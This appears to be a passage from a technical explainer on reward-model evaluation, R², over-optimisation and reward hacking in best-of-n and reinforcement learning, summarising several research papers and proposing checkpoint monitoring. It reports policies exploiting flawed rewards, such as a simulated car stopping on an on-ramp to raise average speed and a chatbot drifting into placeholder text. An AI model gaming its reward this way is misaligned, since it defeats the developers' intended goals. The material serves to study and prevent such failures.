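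The table gives average actual scores calculated from the theorem. The last reward model ranks only the top tenth correctly and reverses the order of the other nine-tenths.

| KL divergence (β) | No errors | Top fifth reversed | Bottom fifth reversed | Right only about the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (0.5) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 0.65 (0.2) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 1.3 (0.1) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
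| 2.0 (0.05) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 2.9 (0.02) | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| R² | 1 | 0.968 | 0.968 | −1.92 |

With the top fifth reversed, the average actual score peaks at 0.85, at a KL divergence of about 1.6, and then falls towards 0.8 as the predicted score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, and it occurs with a reward model that has an R² of 0.968. With the bottom fifth reversed, the result is almost the same as with no errors.

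The theorem also implies that, at a given β, reversing the top share c lowers the average actual score e^((1 − c)/β) times as much as reversing the bottom share c. For c = 0.2, this factor is about 55 at β = 0.2 and about 3,000 at β = 0.1.

The reward model in the last column produces an average actual score of 0.97, close to the best possible, at a KL divergence of 2.9. Most testers would reject this model because its correlation with the actual scores is −0.46. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high-scoring responses, and that ranking the best responses accurately is enough to guide reinforcement learning.

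### When bad responses reach the top

The second conclusion depends on the reward model scoring poor responses below good ones. In the paper's examples it does, even when it misranks the poor responses among themselves. But the weight e^(u/β) applies to the predicted score, so a poor response that gets a very high score counts as part of the top.

A reward model could give its highest scores to the worst 1 percent of responses and rank the other 99 percent perfectly, with each of their scores lowered by 0.01. This is still a rearrangement, so the theorem applies. R² is 0.88, but the average actual score after training reaches 0.81 at a KL divergence of 1.3, then drops to 0.60 at 2.9 and 0.37 at 3.6. Under very strong optimisation, it tends to 0.01.

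*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of the same kind. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability | Actual score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The predicted score is 60 percent real quality and 40 percent a spurious feature, on which the three answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Because the third answer is rare, the squared correlation over the model's own responses is still 0.77. A single response has an average actual score of 0.74, and best-of-4 raises this to 0.84. But as the developer samples more responses, the third answer is more likely to appear among them and be selected. The average falls to 0.76 with best-of-16 and to 0.54 with best-of-64, the latter well below the 0.74 for a single response.

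A test with 100 responses to this prompt would contain about two copies of the third answer. They would lower the squared correlation from 1 to about 0.77, which still looks like a good result. But they would have the highest predicted scores in the sample, so a tester who read the top few responses would probably notice them.

### Refining rubrics on better responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues followed the theorem with a training experiment. They based the reward on rubrics, which list weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller version checked which criteria each response met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

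To refine a rubric, they showed GPT-4.1 two responses to the prompt and asked it to add or change criteria so that the rubric could distinguish the responses. The "good" pairs came from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another version, they chose pairs from 16 responses by a wider range of strong models. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won.

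| Rubrics | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

One great pair beat one good pair in every column, though by only 0.3 points on the LMArena prompts. In longer training runs on medicine and finance, models trained with unrefined rubrics or a single pair peaked early and then got rapidly worse. Models trained with four diverse great pairs declined much later.

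To check whether the rubrics had improved at the top, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often they agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses. One set of pairs came from Qwen3-8B and stood for the high end of the range. The other came from the untrained base model and stood for the low end. Rubrics refined on one great pair agreed with GPT-4.1 on 45.8 percent of the high-end pairs, compared with 42.2 percent for rubrics refined on one good pair. At the low end the order was reversed, at 66.7 and 67.9 percent. (These figures count ties as wrong, so a value below 50 doesn't mean worse than guessing.)

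This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that accuracy at the top matters in practice, because the rubrics with better high-end accuracy produced better models despite slightly worse low-end accuracy. But it is only one comparison, and the next one doesn't fit the pattern. Going from four great pairs to four diverse ones raised every win rate, even though agreement fell from 49.2 to 47.9 percent at the high end and rose from 68.9 to 69.8 percent at the low end. With 1,000 prompts, differences that small could be chance.

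The experiment also doesn't test the theorem directly. That would mean training on two copies of one reward model, one with its ranking damaged at the top and the other at the bottom. Great responses may improve a rubric for other reasons, for example because they contain facts that GPT-4.1 would otherwise have left out of the rubric. And since GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose this design to exclude differences in preference between the source of the reward and the judge. They also used separate professional benchmarks, where using one great pair again beat using one good pair (0.316 against 0.291 on HealthBench, for medicine).

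### Tail competition in best-of-n

For questions with a right answer, best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this comparison as n grows.

Suppose the predicted scores of correct responses follow a normal distribution with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong responses one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. For small n the means therefore matter most, and for large n the standard deviations take over. If correct responses score higher on average but wrong responses are more spread out, accuracy first rises with n and later falls. Setting the two maxima equal gives the crossover:

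n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

If correct responses average one unit higher, and the spread is 1.0 for correct responses and 1.3 for wrong ones, the exponent is 1 / (2 × 0.09), or 5.56, and n* is about 259.

Now swap the spreads, so that correct responses have the 1.3. If half of the responses are correct, R² doesn't change. With labels of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the difference in means contributes 0.25 to the variance of the predicted scores, and the two spreads contribute (1 + 1.69)/2, or 1.345, in either order. After a straight-line mapping, R² is 0.25 / 1.595, or 0.16, in both cases. Ranking accuracy doesn't change either. A random correct response outscores a random wrong one 73 percent of the time in both cases. The results of best-of-n are very different:

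| n | Accuracy, wrong responses more spread out | Accuracy, correct responses more spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 68% | 73% |
| 16 | 71% | 91% |
| 259 | 64% | over 99% |
| 4,096 | 49% | almost 100% |

The crossover formula is a rough guide. In this example accuracy peaks at around n = 16 and doesn't fall below the 50 percent expected from a random pick until n is between 3,000 and 4,000. Yano and colleagues describe n* as an approximation to the point where the wrong responses catch up, not as the best n, although it agreed well with the observed peak in their simulations. The approximation √(2 log n) is too high at moderate n, so a developer shouldn't take n* = 259 to mean that sampling 259 responses is safe.

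Swapping the spreads changes R² slightly when the share of correct responses isn't one half. With one response in ten correct, R² is 0.05 when wrong responses are more spread out and 0.08 when correct ones are.

Yano and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score a dataset with 10,000 responses to each problem, covering 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or coding problem. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong responses were often more spread out, a combination that leads to failure at large n.

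The problem is simpler for reward models that only pass or fail a response. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that, as n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the reward model's precision, the share of passed responses that are correct. Suppose half of all responses are correct. One reward model passes 10 percent of the wrong responses and fails 30 percent of the correct ones, and another passes 30 percent of the wrong ones and fails 10 percent of the correct ones. Both make mistakes on 20 percent of responses, and both have an R² of 0.2. With large n, the first reaches 87.5 percent accuracy and the second only 75 percent, because wrongly failing a correct response does little harm when there are many others to choose from.

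### Accuracy that falls on GSM8K

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested best-of-n with real reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, generated up to 512 responses to each problem, a reward model picked one, and they checked whether that response's final answer was correct. With all three reward models they tried, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n increased.

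With OASST, the reward model studied most closely, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at n = 512. On MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, it fell from 11.5 to 8.5 percent. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent, so almost every answer the reward model selected by the end was wrong.

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses and treated a large prediction error as a sign of an unusual response. Subtracting a penalty for unusualness from the reward score raised peak accuracy on GSM8K to 82.6 percent and accuracy at n = 512 to 81.1 percent. Even ignoring the reward score and picking the least unusual response gave 80.3 percent at n = 512, nearly nine points better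 than picking by the reward score alone.

These results don't show that every reward model fails at large n. All three models were small, and Yu and colleagues chose OASST partly because it did better than two reward models of similar size, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. Yano and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with n on some datasets.

The predicted scores alone may be enough to detect the risk. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) look at how the scores for each prompt are distributed near the maximum. They argue that picking the highest-scoring response works well when very high scores are rare, and that a more cautious rule is better when many responses score near the top. Yano and colleagues object that the distribution of all scores together isn't enough to choose between these rules, because the responses near the top may be correct.

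Measuring best-of-n directly takes at least n responses per prompt, so four are enough for best-of-4, but best-of-512 needs at least 512. A tester with fewer has to rely on a model of the tail of the score distribution, and that model could be wrong. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) worked out how many answers it takes to guarantee the accuracy of a whole best-of-n curve. Some of those answers are needed to calibrate the tail. For one study on the question set MMLU-Pro, they needed 79,133 answers.

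Improving the reward model at the top of the range also takes a lot of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* finds that the gain from optimisation grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. When the amount of data is the limit, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11 percent.

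### Whether the rest of the range matters

Testing a reward model only on the best responses is a mistake when selection is weak, even if errors at the top cause most of the harm. The reward model that is right only about the top tenth gives an average actual score of 0.45 at a KL divergence of 0.15, which is lower than the 0.5 the reference policy gets without any training. The score doesn't get back to 0.5 until the KL divergence reaches about 0.7. A developer who stops training early, or uses a strong KL penalty, would end up with a worse model than the one they started with.

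With best-of-2, the whole range counts and the top has no special role. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, the average actual score of the chosen response is

1/2 + r/6

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual scores. It makes no difference where the errors are. Both reward models with a reversed fifth have r = 0.984 and give 0.664. The one that is right only about the top tenth gives 0.42. It stays below 0.5 up to n = 5, then reaches 0.79 at n = 16 and 0.98 at n = 64. The two reward models in the tail-competition example also gave identical results at n = 2, and so would the two pass-or-fail models, at 65 percent each. In each of these pairs, R² tells the developer what to expect from best-of-2 and misses what happens later.

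A high overall R² also limits the reward model's average error on selected responses. One term in a bound by Hsu and colleagues multiplies the root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses by a factor that grows as selection moves away from that policy. For best-of-n with no ties, the factor is n/√(2n − 1). An R² of 0.968 on scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 means a root mean squared error of 0.052. The average error on the selected responses is then at most 0.06 for n = 2 and 0.15 for n = 16. For n = 512 the limit is 0.83, which is nearly uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1.

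Filtering instead requires the reward model to put responses on the right side of the cutoff. If a developer keeps the top 30 percent of a pool, the order within that 30 percent doesn't matter, so the reward model with the top fifth reversed would select exactly the same responses as a perfect one.

Reinforcement learning is harder to assess, because Theorem 1 assumes that training reaches its optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies the path training takes toward that optimum, using a simplified mathematical model of policy gradient, the usual family of training algorithms. Each response affects the training update in proportion to its current probability times the gap between its predicted score and the current average. Responses that score below the average generally lose probability, so errors among them usually do little harm, which supports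 concentrating on the upper part of the range.

Two of their other results complicate the argument. A response that is very unlikely at the start has little influence for a long time, even if its predicted score is far too high. The rare third answer in the earlier example might therefore never take over in a training run of limited length, although it would usually win best-of-64.

Mediocre responses can also slow training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response had an actual score of 1, a mediocre but more likely response had 0.8, and all the others had −1. When the model was trained on these correct scores, it first moved almost all its probability to the mediocre response and got stuck there. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 lowers R², but it made training faster because the model moved straight to the best response.

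They saw a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two instructions at once. An instruction might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following either could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding it only for following both could teach it both.

Shang and colleagues then changed ranking accuracy to ignore mistakes that are harmless under their theory, which are those where every response that should have lost received a score below the model's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure best predicted the improvement in actual score, as judged by another reward model. The new measure usually did better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4.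 Giving less weight to mistakes on unlikely responses didn't help consistently.

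## What a figure measured before optimisation says about results after it

R² measures a reward model's accuracy on the test responses, which come from the reference policy. Optimisation changes the responses, and reinforcement learning can produce ones that the reference policy would almost never write. The reward model may make errors on these new responses that the test could not detect, in addition to any errors on the highest-scoring responses in the original sample.

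*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars join a highway among human drivers. The aim is short commutes, and the predicted score is the average speed of all the cars. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, one of them stopped indefinitely on the on-ramp. Cars on the highway no longer had to slow down for merging traffic, so average speed rose, while the cars stuck on the ramp never arrived. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a test on normal driving would contain almost no examples of this error.

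### Reward hacking defined by correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward function a correlated proxy if its predicted scores have a positive correlation r with the actual scores on the reference policy's behaviour. This definition doesn't limit errors on behaviour that the reference policy never produces. They define reward hacking as optimising a policy for the predicted score and ending up with a lower average actual score than the reference policy's. If the average actual score rises above the reference policy's, peaks and then falls halfway back, the policy is over-optimised, but this isn't reward hacking by their definition.

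An earlier definition required a proxy to be safe however strongly anyone optimised it. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, only the true reward, up to rescaling, met that requirement. A correlation requirement is much easier to meet, and a tester can measure correlation.

A high R² implies a high r. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the average squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance in actual scores, then r is at least 1 − ε, which means r is at least as high as R². The formula that splits R² into r² and two penalties gives the stronger result that r² is at least as high as R² when R² is positive. An R² of 0.9 therefore means that r is at least about 0.95.

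### Chi-squared divergence and Theorem 5.1

The main theorem in *Correlated Proxies* uses chi-squared divergence (χ²) to measure how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. If a response has probability π under the new policy and π₀ under the reference policy, then

χ² = Σ (π − π₀)² / π₀

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Two identical policies have a χ² of 0. Because of the division by π₀, an increase in a rare response counts heavily. Raising a response's probability from 1 to 10 percent adds 0.81 to χ², while the same nine-point rise from 0.01 percent adds 81. The corresponding terms in KL divergence are 0.23 and 0.61, which are much closer together. If the new policy writes something that the reference policy never writes, χ² is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

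Theorem 5.1 gives a lower limit on the benefit of optimisation:

G ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

- G is the gain in average actual score over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reference policy's actual scores.
- P is the gain in average predicted score, in standard deviations of the reference policy's predicted scores.
- 1 − r² is the share of the variation in actual scores that the predictions leave unexplained, even after the best straight-line rescaling.

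The penalty depends on the unexplained share multiplied by χ². A reward model with half the unexplained share therefore has the same penalty at twice the χ².

The proof is short. Express both kinds of score as standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and call them p and s. Over the reference policy's responses, the quantity p − rs has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can change the average of any quantity by at most √(variance × χ²). The average of p − rs under the new policy is P − rG, so

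P − rG ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²)

and rearranging gives the theorem.

The penalty grows as r falls, so dividing by r does not favour a weak correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain cannot exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. The factor multiplying √χ² is 0.72 for an r² of 0.9 and 0.41 for an r² of 0.5.

### The guarantee for best-of-n

For best-of-n on a single prompt, χ² depends only on n. Rank the reference policy's responses by predicted score, and let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If there are no ties, best-of-n multiplies the response's probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the divergence from this:

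χ² = ∫₀¹ (nuⁿ⁻¹ − 1)² du = (n − 1)² / (2n − 1)

For large n, χ² divergence is about n/2, while KL divergence grows only as fast as log n. Increasing n from 16 to 256 raises KL divergence from 1.8 to 4.5 and χ² divergence from 7.3 to 127.

If the predicted scores are normally distributed, P is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 16, P is 1.766, and a reward model with an r² of 0.9 has a guaranteed gain of

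(1/0.949) × [1.766 − √(0.1 × 7.26)] = 0.96

standard deviations. The table compares guaranteed gains with the gain the developer would get if the relation between predicted and actual scores stayed a straight line all the way up, which is rP.

| n | χ² | Straight-line gain, r² = 0.9 | Guaranteed gain, r² = 0.9 | Guaranteed gain, r² = 0.5 | r² needed for any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
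| 4 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 3.27 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.68 | 0.96 | none | 0.57 |
| 64 | 31.3 | 2.22 | 0.61 | none | 0.82 |
| 256 | 127 | 2.68 | none | none | 0.94 |

The last column comes from setting the bracket in the theorem to zero. There is a guaranteed gain only if

1 − r² < P² / χ²

As n grows, P² grows roughly like 2 log n and χ² like n/2, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. For any given n, a high enough r² guarantees a gain, but an r² below 1 no longer guarantees one once n is large enough.

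### The worst case behind the bound

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) worked out which actual scores would make the result of optimisation worst for a given r. In that worst case, each response's actual score rises with its predicted score but falls in proportion to how much optimisation has raised its probability, so the errors are largest on the responses whose probability has risen most.

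With best-of-256 and an r² of 0.9, a response at the 99th percentile by predicted score would still be 1.9 standard deviations better than average, but one at the 99.9th percentile would be 2.5 standard deviations worse. Best-of-256 would pick responses that are on average 0.77 standard deviations worse than a random pick. A test with 1,000 responses to the prompt would contain only about one above the 99.9th percentile, so the tester could easily miss the problem.

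Liu and colleagues also derive a sharper bound:

G ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

For n = 16 and an r² of 0.9, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.96 to 1.03. It doesn't help where Theorem 5.1 guarantees nothing, because the two bounds reach zero at the same point.

The worst case also shows that regret can be high even when error in the test is low. Regret is the gap between the best average actual score any policy could achieve and the average the optimised policy gets. In that case, the reward model leaves only 10 percent of the variation unexplained, but using it gives worse results than choosing at random. Laidlaw and colleagues can limit regret only if the reference policy is already good. If that policy is within ε standard deviations of the best possible policy, regret after optimisation is at most ε minus the guaranteed gain.

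### When there is no guarantee

Optimisation can still improve the actual reward when no gain is guaranteed. If the relation between predicted and actual reward stays linear, a reward model with an r² of 0.5 gives a gain of 1.25 standard deviations at n = 16 and 2.0 at n = 256, although the guaranteed gain is zero in both cases. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for every r between 0 and 1, there are situations where some policy improves both the predicted and the actual reward but the bound can't rise above zero for any policy.

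Real results can also be better than the guarantee. For best-of-n, the relevant r is the within-prompt correlation. In Landesberg's main test of best-of-4, this was 0.27, so r² was 0.07. That is below the minimum r² of 0.18 in the table for any guarantee at n = 4, but GPT-5's choices still achieved 21 percent of the possible gain.

Noisy labels make the guarantee weaker than it needs to be. The unexplained share includes random rating errors, which optimisation can't exploit because they don't depend on which response the developer selects. Suppose r² is 0.5 against labels with a reliability of 0.6. Dividing 0.5 by 0.6 gives an r² of 0.83 against error-free labels. If the reliability estimate is right, best-of-16 has a guaranteed gain of 0.73 standard deviations instead of none.

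Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy too far for the theorem to guarantee any gain. χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, where KL is the KL divergence. In a post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported that its reinforcement learning runs could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 before the actual score began to fall. At that point, χ² is at least 22,000. With an r² of 0.9, the average predicted score would have to rise by at least 47 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any gain. Even with an r² of 0.999, it would have to rise by at least 4.7 standard deviations. OpenAI's models still improved until the KL divergence reached about 10.

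### Small changes over many steps

Small changes in behaviour can lead an agent that acts many times in a row into unfamiliar situations. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy trained to save money on insulin gave slightly less of it than the reference policy at each step. Its choices at any one glucose level looked similar to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

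The paper proves that a penalty on action probabilities alone can't guarantee an improvement in general, whatever its strength. It therefore calculates χ² over situations and actions together, weighted by how often the policy encounters them. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two approaches are equivalent. For an agent that uses tools over many turns, the test of the reward model would have to include the situations the trained agent gets into, which the reference policy may rarely reach.

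### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition and a χ² penalty in five environments. In each one, predicted and actual scores were correlated under the reference policy, and the correlation broke down when the researchers optimised the predicted score without a penalty. The table gives the median actual score from five training runs, with the best-performing version and strength of the χ² penalty. Higher scores are better, and the units differ between rows.

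| Environment | Flaw in the predicted score | Reference policy | No penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | Rewards low cost instead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot responses | Comes from a small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
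| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only appear watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In the chatbot test, a reward model with 70 million parameters gave the predicted score and one with 8 billion gave the actual score. Optimising without a penalty lowered the actual score by 7.21 points, while optimising with the best χ² penalty raised it by 0.57. The best KL penalty did almost as well, with an actual score of 16.81.

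However, the χ² penalty was easier to tune. It beat the reference policy at five of the nine strengths tested, compared with two of nine for the KL penalty. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained chatbots' responses with the reference policy's, the five runs with the best χ² penalty won 52 to 54 percent of the time. The runs with the best KL penalty won 12 to 54 percent of the time, so at least one did much worse than the reference policy.

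These results support the claim that correlation before optimisation doesn't prevent a collapse afterwards. They are weaker evidence of how much the penalty helps. The "true" reward in the chatbot test was only a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. They also reported the penalty strength that gave the best actual score. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer couldn't identify that strength without access to the true reward.

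The theorem itself suggests a strength. For an objective of the form

average predicted score − λ√χ²

it gives λ = σₚ√(1 − r²), where σₚ is the standard deviation of predicted scores under the reference policy. This is 0.32σₚ for an r² of 0.9 and 0.71σₚ for an r² of 0.5. Liu and colleagues, who assumed that r was unknown, tried several values and chose the one with the best worst-case result. A developer who has labelled responses from the reference policy can estimate r directly.

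Estimating χ² can be harder. In the environments with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate the probability ratios. Liu and colleagues found that this network hadn't been trained for long enough. As a result, the policy still visited situations the reference policy never reached, and the penalty didn't fully reflect these visits. Training the network for longer greatly reduced them.

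### From Gao and colleagues to later work

Researchers had often seen actual scores fall under heavy optimisation before Gao and colleagues measured the effect carefully. They optimised against reward models smaller than their gold reward model and tracked the gold model's score. The gold score followed one kind of curve under best-of-n and another under reinforcement learning. In both cases, the constants in the curve changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the smaller reward model. Researchers can therefore forecast over-optimisation for a larger reward model of the same kind, but only after a series of experiments with smaller ones.

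Theorem 5.1 instead starts from a correlation measurable before any optimisation, though it gives a worst case rather than a typical curve like the one Gao and colleagues fitted. Later experiments also test a more realistic kind of error. In the gold-model setup, the smaller reward models learned from the gold model's labels, so only their limited size and data would make them differ from it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two language models from different companies, neither of which had learned from the other's labels for the experiment. GPT-4o-mini checked responses against a rubric and supplied the training reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per token, acted as the gold judge.

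### Measuring again during training

Every 20 training steps, Yang and colleagues collected new responses from the model and scored them with both judges. The prompts came from a different dataset than the training prompts, with 1,000 in medicine and 368 in science. At each check, they recorded the gold score, the gap between the two judges, the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted, and the reward on the training prompts.

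In medicine, with an 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5 percent near step 200 and had fallen to about 46 percent by step 600. These declines were not visible in the reward on the training prompts, which averaged 98.0 percent in medicine and 94.8 percent in science over the last 200 steps.

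Yang and colleagues base their conclusion on the two curves moving apart, and they don't interpret the size of the gap. If one judge always scores ten points higher than the other, its curve is ten points higher throughout, but this can't make the other curve fall. They acknowledge that the gold judge's errors could change as the model's responses change, but the responses suggest that quality did decline. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every response reached the length limit.

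A developer can use the same approach with any reward model:

1. Before training, choose a fixed set of held-out prompts, label the reference policy's responses to them, and fix the mapping from predicted scores to the scale of the labels.
2. At each checkpoint, sample new responses to those prompts from the current model, score them with the reward model and label them in the same way as before.
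3. Calculate the average actual score, the mean error and the residual spread, and compare them with the values for the reference policy.
4. Stop, or collect more labels, according to a rule chosen before the run.

R² alone is hard to interpret at a checkpoint, because trained models often write more uniform responses. Suppose that at the start, actual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the residual spread is 0.6 and the mean error is 0, so R² is 0.64. Later, the mapped predictions have risen by 1.5 on average and the actual scores by only 0.9, for a mean error of −0.6. The residual spread is still 0.6, but the standard deviation of actual scores has shrunk to 0.7. R² is now

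1 − (0.6² + 0.6²) / 0.7² = −0.47

R-squared would have been 0.27 without the mean error. The fall from 0.64 to 0.27 comes from the narrower range. The rest of the fall comes from the reward model overrating the new responses, which the mean error measures directly.

Using the same prompts at each check makes it easier to detect a decline. If the change in a prompt's score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.8, then with 300 prompts the average change has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.09. A reasonable rule would be to stop when the average actual score is more than 0.1 below its best value at two checks in a row, and to return to the best checkpoint. The developer could also pause when the mean error passes a set limit, even if the actual score is still rising.

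In Yang and colleagues' experiments, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given most of the benefit of their proposed remedy, which was to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. Leaving out about half raised the average gold score over the last 200 steps from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. But the peak scores were much closer, at 31.5 compared with 31.2 percent in medicine and 69.8 compared with 67.5 percent in science. A developer who stops at the peak should then measure that checkpoint again on new prompts.

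Labelling 300 responses at each of 30 checks takes 9,000 labels, which may be too many for human raters. A stronger model can provide the labels at every check, while people rate a sample at a few checks to make sure the stronger model's errors aren't growing.

For best-of-n, the developer can find the turning point without any training. OpenAI's post describes how to estimate the result for every n up to N from the same N labelled responses to a prompt. The estimate weights each response's actual score by the probability that the response has the highest predicted score in a random subset of n. Suppose four responses, ordered from lowest to highest predicted score, have actual scores of 2, 3, 5 and 4. The estimated result is 3.5 for n = 1, 4.17 for n = 2, 4.25 for n = 3 and 4 for n = 4. Averaging these estimates over many prompts shows where a larger n stops helping.

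The new labels can also improve the reward model. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) trained a policy on a flawed reward function, collected preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's, and learned a correction to add to the reward. They then trained a new policy and repeated the process. The method changes little where the original reward agreed with the preferences, and mainly lowers the reward for the less preferred behaviour where it disagreed. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this took substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward function from scratch. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes in their labels.

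Once the reward model has changed, the developer needs to measure R² again on labels that weren't used for the correction. If training continues from the current checkpoint, that checkpoint becomes the new reference policy and χ² resets to 0. The relevant r² is then measured on the checkpoint's own responses, and it may be lower than the original figure because those responses are more alike.

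## Which other measurements to report with R-squared

Two reward models with the same R² on the same test responses and labels can still give a developer very different results, so a test report needs other measurements alongside R². The tester can calculate four of them from the data already collected: pairwise accuracy, agreement on the top tenth, calibration of score margins, and the spread of predicted scores within a prompt.

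### What each measurement catches

| Measurement | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy within prompts | Wrong order among responses to one prompt | Scores that barely differ; the size of each mistake |
| Top-tenth agreement | Good responses missing from the top of the ranking | Wrong order within the top tenth |
| Margin calibration | Score gaps that overstate or understate the chance of a preference | Offsets between prompts |
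| Spread within a prompt | Scores too close together to guide training | Scores that are well spread but wrong |

Pairwise accuracy within prompts is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that the reward model puts in the right order. It isn't affected by offsets between prompts or by stretching the scale, so the scores of a model trained on comparisons don't first have to be mapped to the scale of the actual reward. But every mistake counts equally, so reversing responses rated 5 and 1 lowers accuracy as much as reversing two whose ratings differ by a third of a point.

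If predicted and actual scores are normally distributed, accuracy follows from their correlation:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Top-tenth agreement is the share of responses in the top tenth by actual score that the reward model also places in its top tenth. Under the same assumption, it also depends only on r, though the calculation is longer.

| r | r² | Pairwise accuracy | Top-tenth agreement |
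|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 80% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 86% | 69% |

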